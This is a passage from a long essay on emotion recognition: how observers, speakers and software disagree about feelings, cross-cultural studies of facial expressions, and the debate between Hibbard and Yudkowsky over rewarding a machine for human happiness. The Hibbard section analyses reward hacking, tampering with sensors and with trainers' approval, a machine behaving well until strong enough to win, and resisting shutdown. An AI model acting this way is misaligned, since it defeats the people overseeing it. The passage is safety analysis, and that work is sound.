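| Three people different from the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
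| Five language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

All three groups did badly. The models identified more of the authors' emotions than people did, although the similar annotators matched or beat them on grief, sadness and curiosity. Part of the models' lead may come from the voting. When three people each notice a different emotion in a post, none of those emotions wins the vote, and the models' labels matched one another more than the people's did.

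The writers ticked the emotions their posts expressed, which are not quite the same as what they felt while writing. The list was also so detailed that an annotator who ticked "annoyance" where the writer had ticked "anger" got no credit, so the scores probably exaggerate how badly people misunderstand each other. But observers who miss emotions that a writer meant to express are unlikely to do better with emotions the writer did not express.

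### What speakers say they felt

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* tests whether a system trained on observers' ratings can predict how speakers rate themselves. The researchers trained their systems on part of MSP-Podcast, a collection of 237 hours of speech that observers had rated for valence and arousal, and tested the systems on two other collections that contain self-reports.

The first of these, MuSE, has 273 monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers weren't acting, and they rated their own valence and arousal straight after each monologue. The second is IEMOCAP, in which actors watched recordings of themselves and then rated how they had felt. The test used the 2,411 short clips with these self-ratings. Both collections also have observers' ratings, so the researchers could compare observers, speakers and systems.

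The table shows the CCC for an audio-only system built on the WavLM speech encoder. For MuSE, the first column averages the observers' ratings over each monologue.

| Test | Observers and speakers | System and observers | System and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

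On MuSE, the system predicted observers' arousal ratings fairly well but failed to predict the speakers' own ratings. Systems that read a transcript were better at valence, but they also did worse on speakers' ratings than on observers'. One of them, ModernBERT, scored 0.64 against observers' ratings and about 0.3 against speakers'.

In the first column, the observers' ratings of arousal in MuSE had no useful relation to the speakers' own, so imitating the observers better wouldn't help predict the speakers' ratings. This may be why arousal stayed unpredictable. The researchers think that how activated people feel depends partly on internal cues that others can't observe. A racing heart would be one such cue.

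They also trained systems further on the IEMOCAP self-reports. A text system called Longformer then improved slightly on MuSE, from 0.08 to 0.13 for arousal and from 0.32 to 0.34 for valence. But the sound system's score for valence fell from 0.26 to 0.04, probably because it had learned how actors sound. Two general-purpose language models with no special training did no better, and the stronger one scored 0.04 for arousal and 0.34 for valence.

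The results on IEMOCAP look much better, but they may be weak evidence of what people felt. Actors rated their own emotions after watching themselves on video, so they were partly observers and may have rated how they looked and sounded rather than how they felt at the time. The researchers suggest that this explains why speakers and observers agreed more on IEMOCAP than on MuSE.

### When valence becomes predictable

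The most encouraging result concerns topics that matter to the speaker. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the personal significance of each monologue or clip from 1 to 5. An account of something that happened to the speaker would rate higher than her views on a hypothetical case. They checked how well different systems predicted the speakers' own valence ratings at each level of significance.

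On MuSE, gpt-oss-20B had a CCC of 0.80 at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but near zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, it scored 0.70 and 0.65 at the top two levels and around 0.25 at the bottom two. Two of the text systems did about as well as gpt-oss-20B at level 5 on MuSE, so the result isn't only due to a language model's agreement with its own output.

This makes sense, because people talking about something they care about usually reveal whether it is good or bad for them. For example, "The refund will arrive after my rent is due" reveals far more than "That's fine". A cautious system could therefore report valence only when a customer is discussing something important to them.

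But the effect may be smaller than it looks. People probably have stronger feelings about important topics, both pleasant and unpleasant, so their ratings would be more spread out, which would raise a system's CCC even if its typical error stayed the same. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence on MuSE (0.01), which they take as evidence that significance captures more than how strong the feeling is. But significance could still reflect only strength of feeling, because very pleasant and very unpleasant topics would cancel out in such a correlation. The researchers also checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand. A better test would compare the size of the errors at each level of significance.

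### How the errors add up

A company that tests its software only against observers can easily overstate how well it detects feelings. Suppose there are six possible emotions. The software matches the observers 80% of the time, and the observers match the speaker 60% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent and evenly spread over the other emotions, the software matches the speaker about half of the time:

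$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.496$$

The first term covers cases where the software's answer matches the observers' and is correct. The second covers cases where the observers are wrong and the software happens to pick the correct emotion from the five they didn't choose.

Real errors are unevenly spread. Giordano and colleagues found that their models mostly confused the same pairs of emotions as human listeners, which makes it more likely that two mistakes cancel out. But the software and the observers are both wrong in only 8% of these cases, so even if their mistakes always cancelled, the software would match the speaker only 56% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, the same two percentages are compatible with a match rate anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the only way to find the actual rate is to ask the speakers.

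### Self-reports can be wrong too

People also misreport their own emotions because they forget, pick the wrong word or give the answer that makes them look better. The customers who chose "label not found" couldn't name what they felt. If callers report their emotion correctly 90% of the time, even perfect software would match their reports only 90% of the time. Some of the disagreement between observers and speakers therefore comes from speakers misreporting what they felt.

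The timing of a self-report also matters. The speakers in MuSE answered while the feeling was fresh, but had to sum up two minutes in one rating. Li and colleagues' participants labelled posts that could be a year old.

Observers' labels are still not a better measure of feelings than the speaker's own report, because the speaker has information that observers lack. The most convincing evidence would come from asking people how they feel at the time, more than once, and checking whether their answers fit what they do next. If a caller says she isn't annoyed and then closes her account, both her answer and her action are evidence of how she felt.

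Observers' labels are the right ones for some purposes. Giordano and colleagues point out that a search tool may need to find recordings by how they sound to listeners, while an archive may need to record what the actors were trying to perform. A bank that trains its staff to sound friendlier should ask how customers hear them. But if it wants to find customers in distress, it needs to know how they feel, and asking "Is this delay going to cause you problems?" may work better than any software.

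### Matching faces to stories

Cultural differences between observers and the people they observe are a further source of error. Ekman and Friesen's best-known evidence that this error is small comes from people in Papua New Guinea who had little contact with the West. The researchers told them a short story through a translator, such as "He is looking at something which smells bad", and asked them to pick the matching face from two or three photographs. People mostly picked the face Americans would pick.

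This method can produce high agreement even if people recognise very little. Suppose the story is about a death, and the photographs show a pout, a scowl and a smile. Someone who can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones will rule out the smile and guess between the other two. She will be right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for blind guessing. If the only choices are a pout and a smile, she will always be right. She also knows from the story which emotion to look for, and might never have seen it in the face otherwise.

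Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, counted six published experiments that compared Western participants with people from remote cultures. Four supplied emotion words or stories, and two let people describe the faces freely. Strong agreement appeared only in experiments that supplied words or stories.

Gendron and colleagues, including Barrett, tested the effect of the words directly. They worked with the Himba, who herd cattle and goats in remote north-western Namibia, and with visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six African American people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants in each country sorted them freely. The others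 regularly heard a list of the six categories in their own language.

Without the words, the Americans' piles had features of the supposedly universal pattern, but the Himba's did not. With the words, both groups moved closer to that pattern, but large differences remained. When naming their piles, the Americans used about 4.5 emotion words such as "sadness" on average, and the Himba used fewer than one.

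The names participants gave their piles are weaker evidence than how they sorted the faces. Someone who calls a pile "laughing" may still understand that the people in it are happy. Sorting photographs of strangers may also be a more familiar task in Boston than in a Himba village, and the researchers had to explain it again to some Himba participants who had started sorting the faces by person. But unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain why hearing emotion words changed the results in both countries.

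### A gasp that looks like a threat

*The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 36 young people aged 9 to 15 in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. The researchers, who spoke the local language, showed them a set of six faces, named an emotion and asked who felt it. The participants could also say that the right face wasn't there or that they didn't know.

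Everyone chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. Only 39% chose the gasping face for fear, and only 22% chose the wrinkled nose for disgust. For anger, only 6% chose the scowl, while 56% chose the gasping face. When the researchers asked another 36 young people who was making a threat, 69% chose the gasping face.

The researchers hadn't expected this result, so they ran a second study with 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents. This time they avoided emotion words and asked which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47%.

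These choices were about still photographs of white strangers, so they don't show what Trobrianders' own faces do when they are angry. However, Crivelli and colleagues cite field observations of similar faces used as threats in other small-scale societies and in Maori ceremonial dances. If they are right, software that labels a gasping face "frightened" could mistake an attacker for a victim.

### The case for partial universality

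Even so, people from different cultures understand some of each other's expressions. All 36 Trobrianders in the emotion test connected the smile with happiness. Gendron and colleagues also cite researchers who concluded that Himba and British people recognise emotions in each other's wordless sounds, such as laughs and screams.

The broadest evidence comes from Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady's meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). They found that people recognised emotions across cultures more accurately than chance, but did better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact. The meta-analysis covered 87 articles and more than 22,000 participants, according to *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, which accompanies Barrett's book *How Emotions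 Are Made*. Agreement on posed faces averaged just below 80% within cultures and 68% across them.

Most of these studies made people choose from a list. Gendron and colleagues note that this was so common that Elfenbein and Ambady couldn't compare it with other methods. But recognising valence, or whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 68% on its own. Someone who could recognise only valence and had to choose among six equally common emotions would get the happy faces right and guess among the other five, scoring 33% on average. If she could also recognise surprise, she would average 50%. So people in these studies probably recognised more than valence, although most of them had some exposure to Western culture and may have learned its stereotypes.

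The pattern holds for voices too. Laukka and Elfenbein, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in voices from other cultures more often than chance, and again did better with voices from their own group.

Defenders of universality no longer claim much more than this. In an article published alongside Barrett's review, Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner argue that people express more than 20 emotions, using the voice and body as well as the face, and that the expressions vary with culture and situation. Cowen and Keltner later studied millions of videos and found similar links between facial expressions and situations around the world, which fits this view. Gendron and colleagues also expect some agreement across cultures, because people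 everywhere perceive valence and arousal and encounter some of the same situations. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people also share categories such as anger and fear.

However that dispute is resolved, a company that sells emotion detectors abroad should test them with people from the new country. If human accuracy falls by about 12 points across cultures, even with posed faces and a list of answers to choose from, the company should expect its software to lose some accuracy too.

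### Machines in other languages

All four collections that Chou examined are in English. *BRIGHTER* (2025) is an attempt to fill this gap for text. It contains messages in 28 languages, mostly from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America, which have had little data of this kind. Fluent speakers labelled the messages and could give one message several emotions. The researchers tested systems within one language and across languages, with and without large language models, and found that performance varied widely between languages and kinds of text. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) is a competition with the same aim, and its organisers include researchers at universities in Nigeria, South Africa and Ethiopia.

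A low score in one language can have several causes. The system may have learned from less text in that language, or the messages may come from a source where people are more sarcastic. The annotators may agree less, which limits any system's score. Speakers of that language may also express emotions differently. To separate these causes, researchers would need similar kinds of text in each language and a measure of how well a new human reader does the same task.

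Speech adds another problem because languages use pitch differently. This is one of several possible reasons software did so badly in the Shenzhen spine clinic. Researchers could train one system on English and another on Mandarin, using similar recordings, and then test both on new Mandarin speakers. The difference in accuracy would show how much accuracy a bank loses by using English-trained software on Mandarin calls.

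### Differences within a society

Accuracy also varies widely between people who speak the same language. Mitra and colleagues' best system for individual speakers had an average recall of 68% over six emotions on podcast speech. When they scored each speaker separately, only 39% of speakers had an average recall above 50%, and only 5% above 75%. Some of this spread is chance, because a speaker with only a few clips of an emotion can get a very high or very low score. But a customer will care about her own score rather than the average.

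The same researchers compared women and men in a smaller collection of conversations. The software's average recall was above 75% for about 14% of the men but only 7% of the women. The researchers call the effect of gender significant, but the collection has only 85 speakers, so the gap could come down to about three people. They would need a much larger sample to tell whether the software works less well for women.

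In these studies, the clearest gap related to race is between human annotators. In Li and colleagues' study, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29% of the writer's emotions, compared with 24% for other annotators. The difference was statistically significant, but the study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of race. Telling the language models about the writer's background improved their labels only slightly. Elfenbein and Ambady found that members of majority groups were worse at judging the emotions of minority members than the other way round.

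This matters for AI systems trained on labels chosen by majority vote. If four of five annotators belong to the majority group, they can outvote the one who understands a minority speaker best, and the system learns their mistake. A test labelled the same way won't reveal the problem, because if annotators tend to hear anger in one group's voices, a system that copies them will score well. The three older models that named posed expressions equally well for actors of different races may still have this fault with ordinary faces.

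Older people are another group that training data often leaves out. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues, 2025) tested standard software on videos of 78 people aged 65 and over talking to a virtual coach. The software agreed well with human annotators about happy faces, but it often labelled neutral faces as sad. It also labelled many thoughtful faces as sad, partly because it had no "thoughtful" option. A separate text system often classed negative statements as neutral.

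The study had no younger group for comparison, so it can't show how much of this is due to age. The face software was right only 63% of the time on the standard photographs used to test it, and it might call young people's neutral faces sad too. Whatever the cause, a care home that used it would probably get many false reports of sad residents.

Some medical conditions change people's expressions. Parkinson's disease can make the face stiff, so a person may be delighted and hardly smile. Autistic people may show feelings in ways that non-autistic observers misread. Labels from typical observers are least reliable for these people, and testing a system against those labels would hide the errors. Li and colleagues' result suggests that annotators with the same condition might do better, but the study matched people only by age, gender and race.

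A failure of this kind would barely lower overall accuracy. Suppose that 2% of a bank's callers have such a condition, and that its software correctly reads the emotions of 30% of them and 70% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 69.2%, compared with 70% without them. A random test of 1,000 callers would include about 20 people with the condition, so the bank could estimate the software's accuracy for them only to within about 20 percentage points. To measure the gap properly, the bank would have to recruit more people with the condition and ask them how they felt.

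## The proposal to reward a machine for human happiness

If a bank's software misreads callers' emotions, the bank can go back to asking them how they feel. Mistakes are far more serious when a machine is also rewarded for the emotions it detects. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a machine rewarded for human happiness in 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that it would destroy the world. Hibbard later accepted that the design had a serious flaw, though not the one that Yudkowsky's most famous example illustrates.

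### A recogniser as a source of values

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and machines much more intelligent than humans soon after. He thought they would run on internet servers and talk with billions of people at once. To make them safe, he wanted them to love everyone unconditionally, meaning that they would want people to be happy and prosper.

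Hibbard proposed first training relatively simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforces its behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. The second machine would learn to predict future happiness, much as investors use software to predict share prices, and these predictions would also guide its behaviour. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

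The column contains no equations, but the central idea is easy to write as one:

$$r_t = R(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the machine's cameras and microphones record at time $t$, $R$ is the recogniser, and $r_t$ is the reward. The machine chooses the actions that it expects to produce the largest total reward over time:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(o_t)\right]$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A person's happiness appears in neither formula and affects the reward only indirectly. Her feelings influence her expression, which influences the recording, which the recogniser turns into a number. Her distress would lower that number but, unlike in some other designs, would not disturb the machine's own internal state.

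### Why emotions instead of laws

The best-known alternative in 2001 was Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from his science fiction, which forbid a robot to harm people, then require it to obey them, then to protect itself. Hibbard thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he added that the laws would be no safeguard if machines interpreted them, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human interpreters.

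Hibbard also thought that intelligent behaviour has to be learned, because the world is too complicated for fixed rules. Learning needs values to reinforce it, and he thought people's happiness should supply them, since democracy already relies on people to judge their own interests. He thought the machines should have no values in their own interest. They would still have some goals of their own, such as more accurate predictions, but he considered these safe because they would serve human happiness.

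His case against laws is convincing, but a reward can have loopholes too. A machine searching for the easiest way to raise $R(o_t)$ is much like the lawyer. If it predicts that people would be less happy, by its own measure, after switching it off, it also has a reason to stop them.

### Counting each person

Hibbard saw from the start that a machine built to maximise average happiness could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If three people score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, and it rises to 0.85 when the third person dies. He wanted the machine to care about each person separately, as a mother does, and to concentrate on those who need it most.

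He made this more precise in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), where he proposed that the machine give unhappiness more weight than happiness and keep counting the dead at the lowest possible score. In the example, the third person's death would then lower the average to 0.57. This removes the reward for killing her, but it gives little protection to someone whose score is already at the minimum and whom the machine doesn't expect to recover.

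The same paper gives long-term happiness a heavy weight and lets the recogniser keep learning by rewarding it when people agree with it. By 2008, in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction".

In June 2006, Hibbard suggested averaging to avoid rewarding a simple increase in population. But an average would also reward the machine for creating people who are easy to please. In the example, adding ten people who each score 1 would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.91.

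### Ways to raise the reward

Each step from a person's feeling to the machine's reward gives the machine a way to raise its score. Suppose the bank uses Hibbard's reward for software that handles video calls, and the software has unusually wide powers.

| Way to raise the score | Example | Does it help the caller? |
|---|---|---|
| Help the person | Pay the refund today | Yes |
| Alter her feelings directly | Give her a euphoric drug | Probably not |
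| Change her expression | Pay customers a small bonus for smiling on camera | Hardly |
| Change the sensor | Replace the camera feed with a recording of a happy customer | No |
| Change who is observed | Hang up on angry callers and chat with cheerful ones | No |

The reward is the same however the score rises, so the software will tend to choose the cheapest way to raise it, and the refund is the only item in the table that costs the bank the full amount it owes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call failures of this kind "reward hacking" and trace them to giving a system the wrong objective.

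### The tiny smiley faces

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's values might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. He used the example to make an argument about how learning works.

A recogniser learns from a finite set of labelled examples, and many different rules fit the same examples. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considers black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are $2^{65{,}536}$ such pictures, and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways of dividing them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining ways, so a million labels would still leave a vast number. How a system classifies a new kind of picture therefore depends on the rules its learning method favours, which may not be the ones its designers intended.

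He illustrates this with a story about a neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The network passed a test on new photographs because tanks and clouds also appeared together in those. He never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true.

What a person counts as a smile depends on why they are classifying it. Someone sorting artworks would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, although hers isn't a real face. Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard finds it obvious that a microscopic smiley doesn't count because Hibbard knows what he wants the machine to do. The labelled examples don't contain that knowledge.

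Trainers also couldn't easily add the missing examples. In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky pointed out that a young AI can't yet fill the galaxy with pictures, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can, the reward from the pictures would outweigh any number of frowns from its trainers.

### Hibbard's defence

Hibbard thought this was absurd. He replied in an email of 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would certainly not mistake a tiny picture for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, because the machine Yudkowsky imagined is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

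He also objected to the tank story. He argued that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem rather than a particular algorithm, so the failure of a primitive neural network proves nothing about reinforcement learning in general. In his view, a critic should show either that the whole approach fails or that a strong version fails, one with an accurate recogniser that keeps learning and a machine that understands what makes each person happy in the long run.

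Hibbard's best reply, in his email of 15 June 2006, was that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn the categories people share if its learning were rewarded for agreeing with people. People constantly rely on these shared categories, and they share them well enough to understand each other. Some cases would remain ambiguous, but practically everyone agrees that a tiny smiley face is not a human.

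### Would a better recogniser solve the problem?

Hibbard was largely right about the smiley faces. Current multimodal language models can tell a drawing of a smile from a smiling person, and a far more capable system could surely do so too. But Yudkowsky had already conceded in an email of 12 June that a superintelligence could tell them apart. He asked whether it would put them in the categories its designers wanted, and he thought more computing power wouldn't settle that.

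The charge of contradiction also does not account for the 2001 design, in which one part of the machine plans and a separate recogniser, fixed in advance, assigns the reward. The planner could correctly identify its output as pictures and still have no reason to stop producing them if the recogniser scored them as happy people.

Systems that recognise emotion in faces usually learn from photographs and videos, so their training data contains many pictures of smiling people labelled "happy". A picture or recording of a smile shown to the camera would look much like this training data.

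Hibbard's 2004 version is stronger because people can correct the recogniser. But their agreement then becomes a second signal that the machine could influence by pressuring them, misleading them or imitating their approval. Yudkowsky expected the machine to mass-produce something that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

Higher accuracy doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a recogniser wrongly gives the top score to one situation in a million. It would probably make no errors in an ordinary test. But a machine that considers a billion possible situations would find about 1,000 of these errors, and it needs only one that is easier to bring about than human happiness. The designers would need a recogniser with no errors the machine could exploit, which is much harder to achieve or verify than high average accuracy.

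A machine rewarded for smiles would be rewarded whether or not people were happy, even if it recognised smiles perfectly. Yudkowsky imagines such a machine wiring someone's face into a permanent smile. Measuring her happiness directly would prevent that, but the machine could then raise her happiness in ways she wouldn't choose. Better recognition helps when the recogniser fails to detect what its designers want to reward, but not when they have chosen the wrong thing to reward.

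### A drug for happiness

Yudkowsky had raised this problem in 2003, when he said that "euphoride", an imaginary drug, would satisfy Hibbard's reward. In this case the recogniser could be entirely accurate, because people on the drug would feel wonderful.

In his reply of 30 May 2003, Hibbard said that an intelligent machine builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the distant effects of its actions, rather than simply responding to immediate rewards. This model would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom, health and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. A baby begins with the simple values of touch, warmth and milk, and these grow into love for its mother. Hibbard likewise valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but this never made him want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

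This is a serious answer for ordinary drugs. Suppose a drug gives a person a score of 1 for a year and then leaves her at 0.2 for nine years, while a good life would give her 0.7 every year. Over ten years the drug scores 2.8 and the good life scores 7, so a machine that values the long term will avoid the drug. But a drug that never wore off would score 10, and an accurate model of the world would predict this too, making the machine more likely to use that drug.

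The comparison with babies is harder to dismiss. People seem to develop rich attachments from simple rewards, and many would refuse a lifetime of artificial bliss. A learning machine might likewise come to value what usually earns its reward rather than the reward itself. Hibbard's design doesn't rely on this, because it gives the machine predicted happiness as its value and has it learn whatever behaviour increases it. A machine that came to value something else might be kinder than its reward requires, or much less kind, and the design provides no way to know which.

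Hibbard also complained that this objection would count against any measurable goal. He thought vaguer goals were no safer, because people who wanted to evade the rules could interpret such goals as they pleased. This is a good point against anyone who offers only vague goals as an alternative, but it doesn't make his measurable goal safe.

### Good behaviour while weak

Yudkowsky thought that building a small version of the machine and watching it would do little to settle the argument. A weak machine can earn smiles only by pleasing people, so it will behave well whether it values their welfare or just their expressions. A somewhat stronger one might calculate that it would lose a fight with humans and wait until it could win.

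With invented numbers, suppose that a safe design has a 99% chance of passing the tests and a dangerous one has a 95% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should barely change her mind after a pass:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51$$

This argument concerns what tests can show and isn't evidence that the design is dangerous. Developers could improve the tests by giving the machine simulated powers, such as control of its own camera, and seeing whether it uses them. If only 30% of dangerous designs passed such a test, a pass would raise the probability of safety to about 77%. However, a capable machine might recognise the simulation, and developers can't simulate powers they haven't thought of.

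### The error Hibbard acknowledged

In September 2012, Hibbard published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He now thought the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with identifying the general problem. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but called it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

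In the smiley-face failure, the recogniser gives a high score when nobody is happy. In the failure Hibbard described, people really are satisfied, and the recogniser correctly detects it. This second failure is closer to Yudkowsky's drug, and it is worse for the original proposal because improving the recogniser can't fix it.

Hibbard's replacement, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), has two stages. The first system observes people and learns a model of the world, including each person's values, but takes no action except to report the model. The second system acts. To evaluate a possible future, it shows that future to its model of each person as she is now and asks for a score from 0 to 1:

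$$U(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_d^{\text{now}}(z_d)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a fixed list of people, $z_d$ is what happens to person $d$ in the possible future $z$, and $u_d^{\text{now}}$ is the score that her present self would give that outcome. The function $f$ makes a gain count more when the person receiving it is badly off.

If the machine altered the bank's caller so that three-week delays delighted her, her altered self would give that future a 1, but her present self might give it 0.1, and only the present score counts. The fixed list of people also removes the incentive to create people who are easy to please. To discourage tampering with the sensors, Hibbard borrowed an idea from his *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and defined the machine's goal over its model of the world rather than its raw observations. Covering its camera with a picture of happy people would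 then not achieve the goal, because the machine's model would still represent the picture as a picture.

The new design asks a simulated person what she thinks of a future, and no longer uses emotion recognition as its reward. How happy she looks in that future is at most one factor in her answer.

Hibbard pointed out several of the proposal's problems. He couldn't prove that it avoids all unintended behaviour, and a simulated person who views a future isn't living it. People's values also change, so the machine should update its model of those values, but he acknowledged that this could bring new risks. In 2019, Hibbard added that the design isn't practically computable and called the weighting function "a hack". He also warned against using AI to engineer people's preferences.

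In the first stage, the system learns by observing people's conversations with many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents", so the design requires safe AI to exist already. Its protections also depend on an accurate model of each person. A machine with a poor model of the caller might predict that she would welcome a change she would hate. Years later, Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposed another way to stop machines corrupting the source of their rewards.

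### What would have to be true

For the 2001 proposal to work, the recogniser would have to measure happiness rather than its outward signs. Existing systems are far from doing this; in MuSE, their results matched speakers' own ratings only weakly. The recogniser would also have to remain accurate in situations nobody has seen before, including any that the machine creates to raise its score.

The machine would need to be unable, or have no reason, to tamper with its sensors, the recogniser or the people whose agreement trains the recogniser. It would also have to gain nothing by changing who is counted. Finally, happiness would have to be what people want from the machine, even when it can make them happy by altering them. Hibbard's own 2012 note is a strong reason to think this last condition is false.

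A limited machine could work under a weaker condition, that helping people is the easiest way it can raise its score. For example, a music player rewarded when its owner smiles can only choose songs. It can't drug her or replace its camera feed, so it will probably learn to play music she likes. Developers who train today's systems on users' reactions rely on the same condition, and have to check it again whenever they give a system a new ability.

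## Whether sensing distress makes an agent care about it

Hibbard's 2001 machine would have received less reward when people were sad, but their sadness would not have affected it in any other way. People usually respond differently. If a bank customer starts to cry on the phone, the employee is likely to feel bad too, and may waive a charge partly for that reason. Some researchers want to give machines a similar motive by making another's distress disturb the machine's own state. They think a machine that only detects distress has no reason to respond to it, and they often compare such a machine to a psychopath.

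### Distress as a brake on violence

Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows signs of submission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a similar mechanism, which responds to sad and fearful expressions. *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, by Blair, Marsh and colleagues, describes the steps. A distressed face captures the observer's attention, increases her physiological arousal and usually makes her freeze. A child who hits another child and sees him cry therefore finds this unpleasant, and after enough such experiences even the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant. Blair suggested that this process fails in psychopathy, a condition marked by little empathy or guilt and often by antisocial behaviour.

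If the hypothesis is right, someone who never learned to mind other people's distress should find it hard to distinguish harming someone from breaking a convention, and people with psychopathy do find this hard. Children make the distinction from about the age of three. If no rule forbids either, they are more likely to accept talking in class than hitting. People treat even an invented offence as a moral matter if they are told that X "has done dool" and made Y cry, but as a breach of convention if they are told only that the teacher scolded X for it.

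Autistic children often have difficulty with theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want, yet they can tell moral offences from conventional ones. Blair and his colleagues conclude that people can develop an aversion to harming others without theory of mind.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that Blair's mechanism would lead people to see wrongdoing in too many cases. The distress a hurricane causes upsets us, but we don't think the hurricane did anything wrong. The mechanism may explain why people dislike causing harm, but a moral judgement requires more than dislike.

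### Do psychopaths miss distress or ignore it?

Blair's hypothesis is compatible with two failures. A psychopath might not notice that his victim is frightened, or he might notice and not react. Better emotion recognition would help with only the first.

Adults with many psychopathic traits seem to be slightly worse at recognising emotions. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025) combined 13 studies and found a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.41. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen person with many psychopathic traits would do worse than a randomly chosen person with few. The chance would be 50% if the groups did not differ.

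Earlier meta-analyses also found deficits in recognising emotions, but disagreed about what they mean. *Not just fear and sadness*, by Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, found deficits for several emotions, in voices as well as faces. *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths*, by Wilson, Juodis and Porter (2011), found larger deficits for some emotions in studies where participants had to answer in words, so part of the difficulty may lie in naming an emotion rather than seeing it. Marsh and Blair's meta-analysis found that antisocial people were worse at recognising fear and sadness but, according to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, found no difference between those with and without psychopathy.

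A gap this small is a poor explanation for a lack of remorse. Most people with many psychopathic traits can presumably see that a sobbing victim is upset. If the failure lies between noticing and reacting, their bodies should react less to other people's distress. *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions*, a study of men in prison, found that psychopathy was unrelated to changes in heart rate and skin conductance. However, the emotional faces didn't arouse the men more than neutral ones did, so the study was a weak test.

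Some people combine a good understanding of others with little concern for them. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, note that psychologists call this "dark" empathy when it helps someone manipulate others. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, describes "successful" psychopaths, who lack empathy and remorse but are controlled enough to pursue their interests strategically. Such people may read faces about as well as anyone else. Only 13 of the 33 studies in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* linked psychopathy to lower accuracy, and most of those 13 tested offenders or forensic patients rather than the general public. (Researchers also test offenders more often, which may explain some of that pattern.)

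*Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a meta-analysis of 38 studies, with 13,082 participants, that found a small positive association between accuracy at recognising emotions in faces and cognitive empathy (knowing what others feel). The links with affective empathy (sharing what others feel) are weak or inconsistent.

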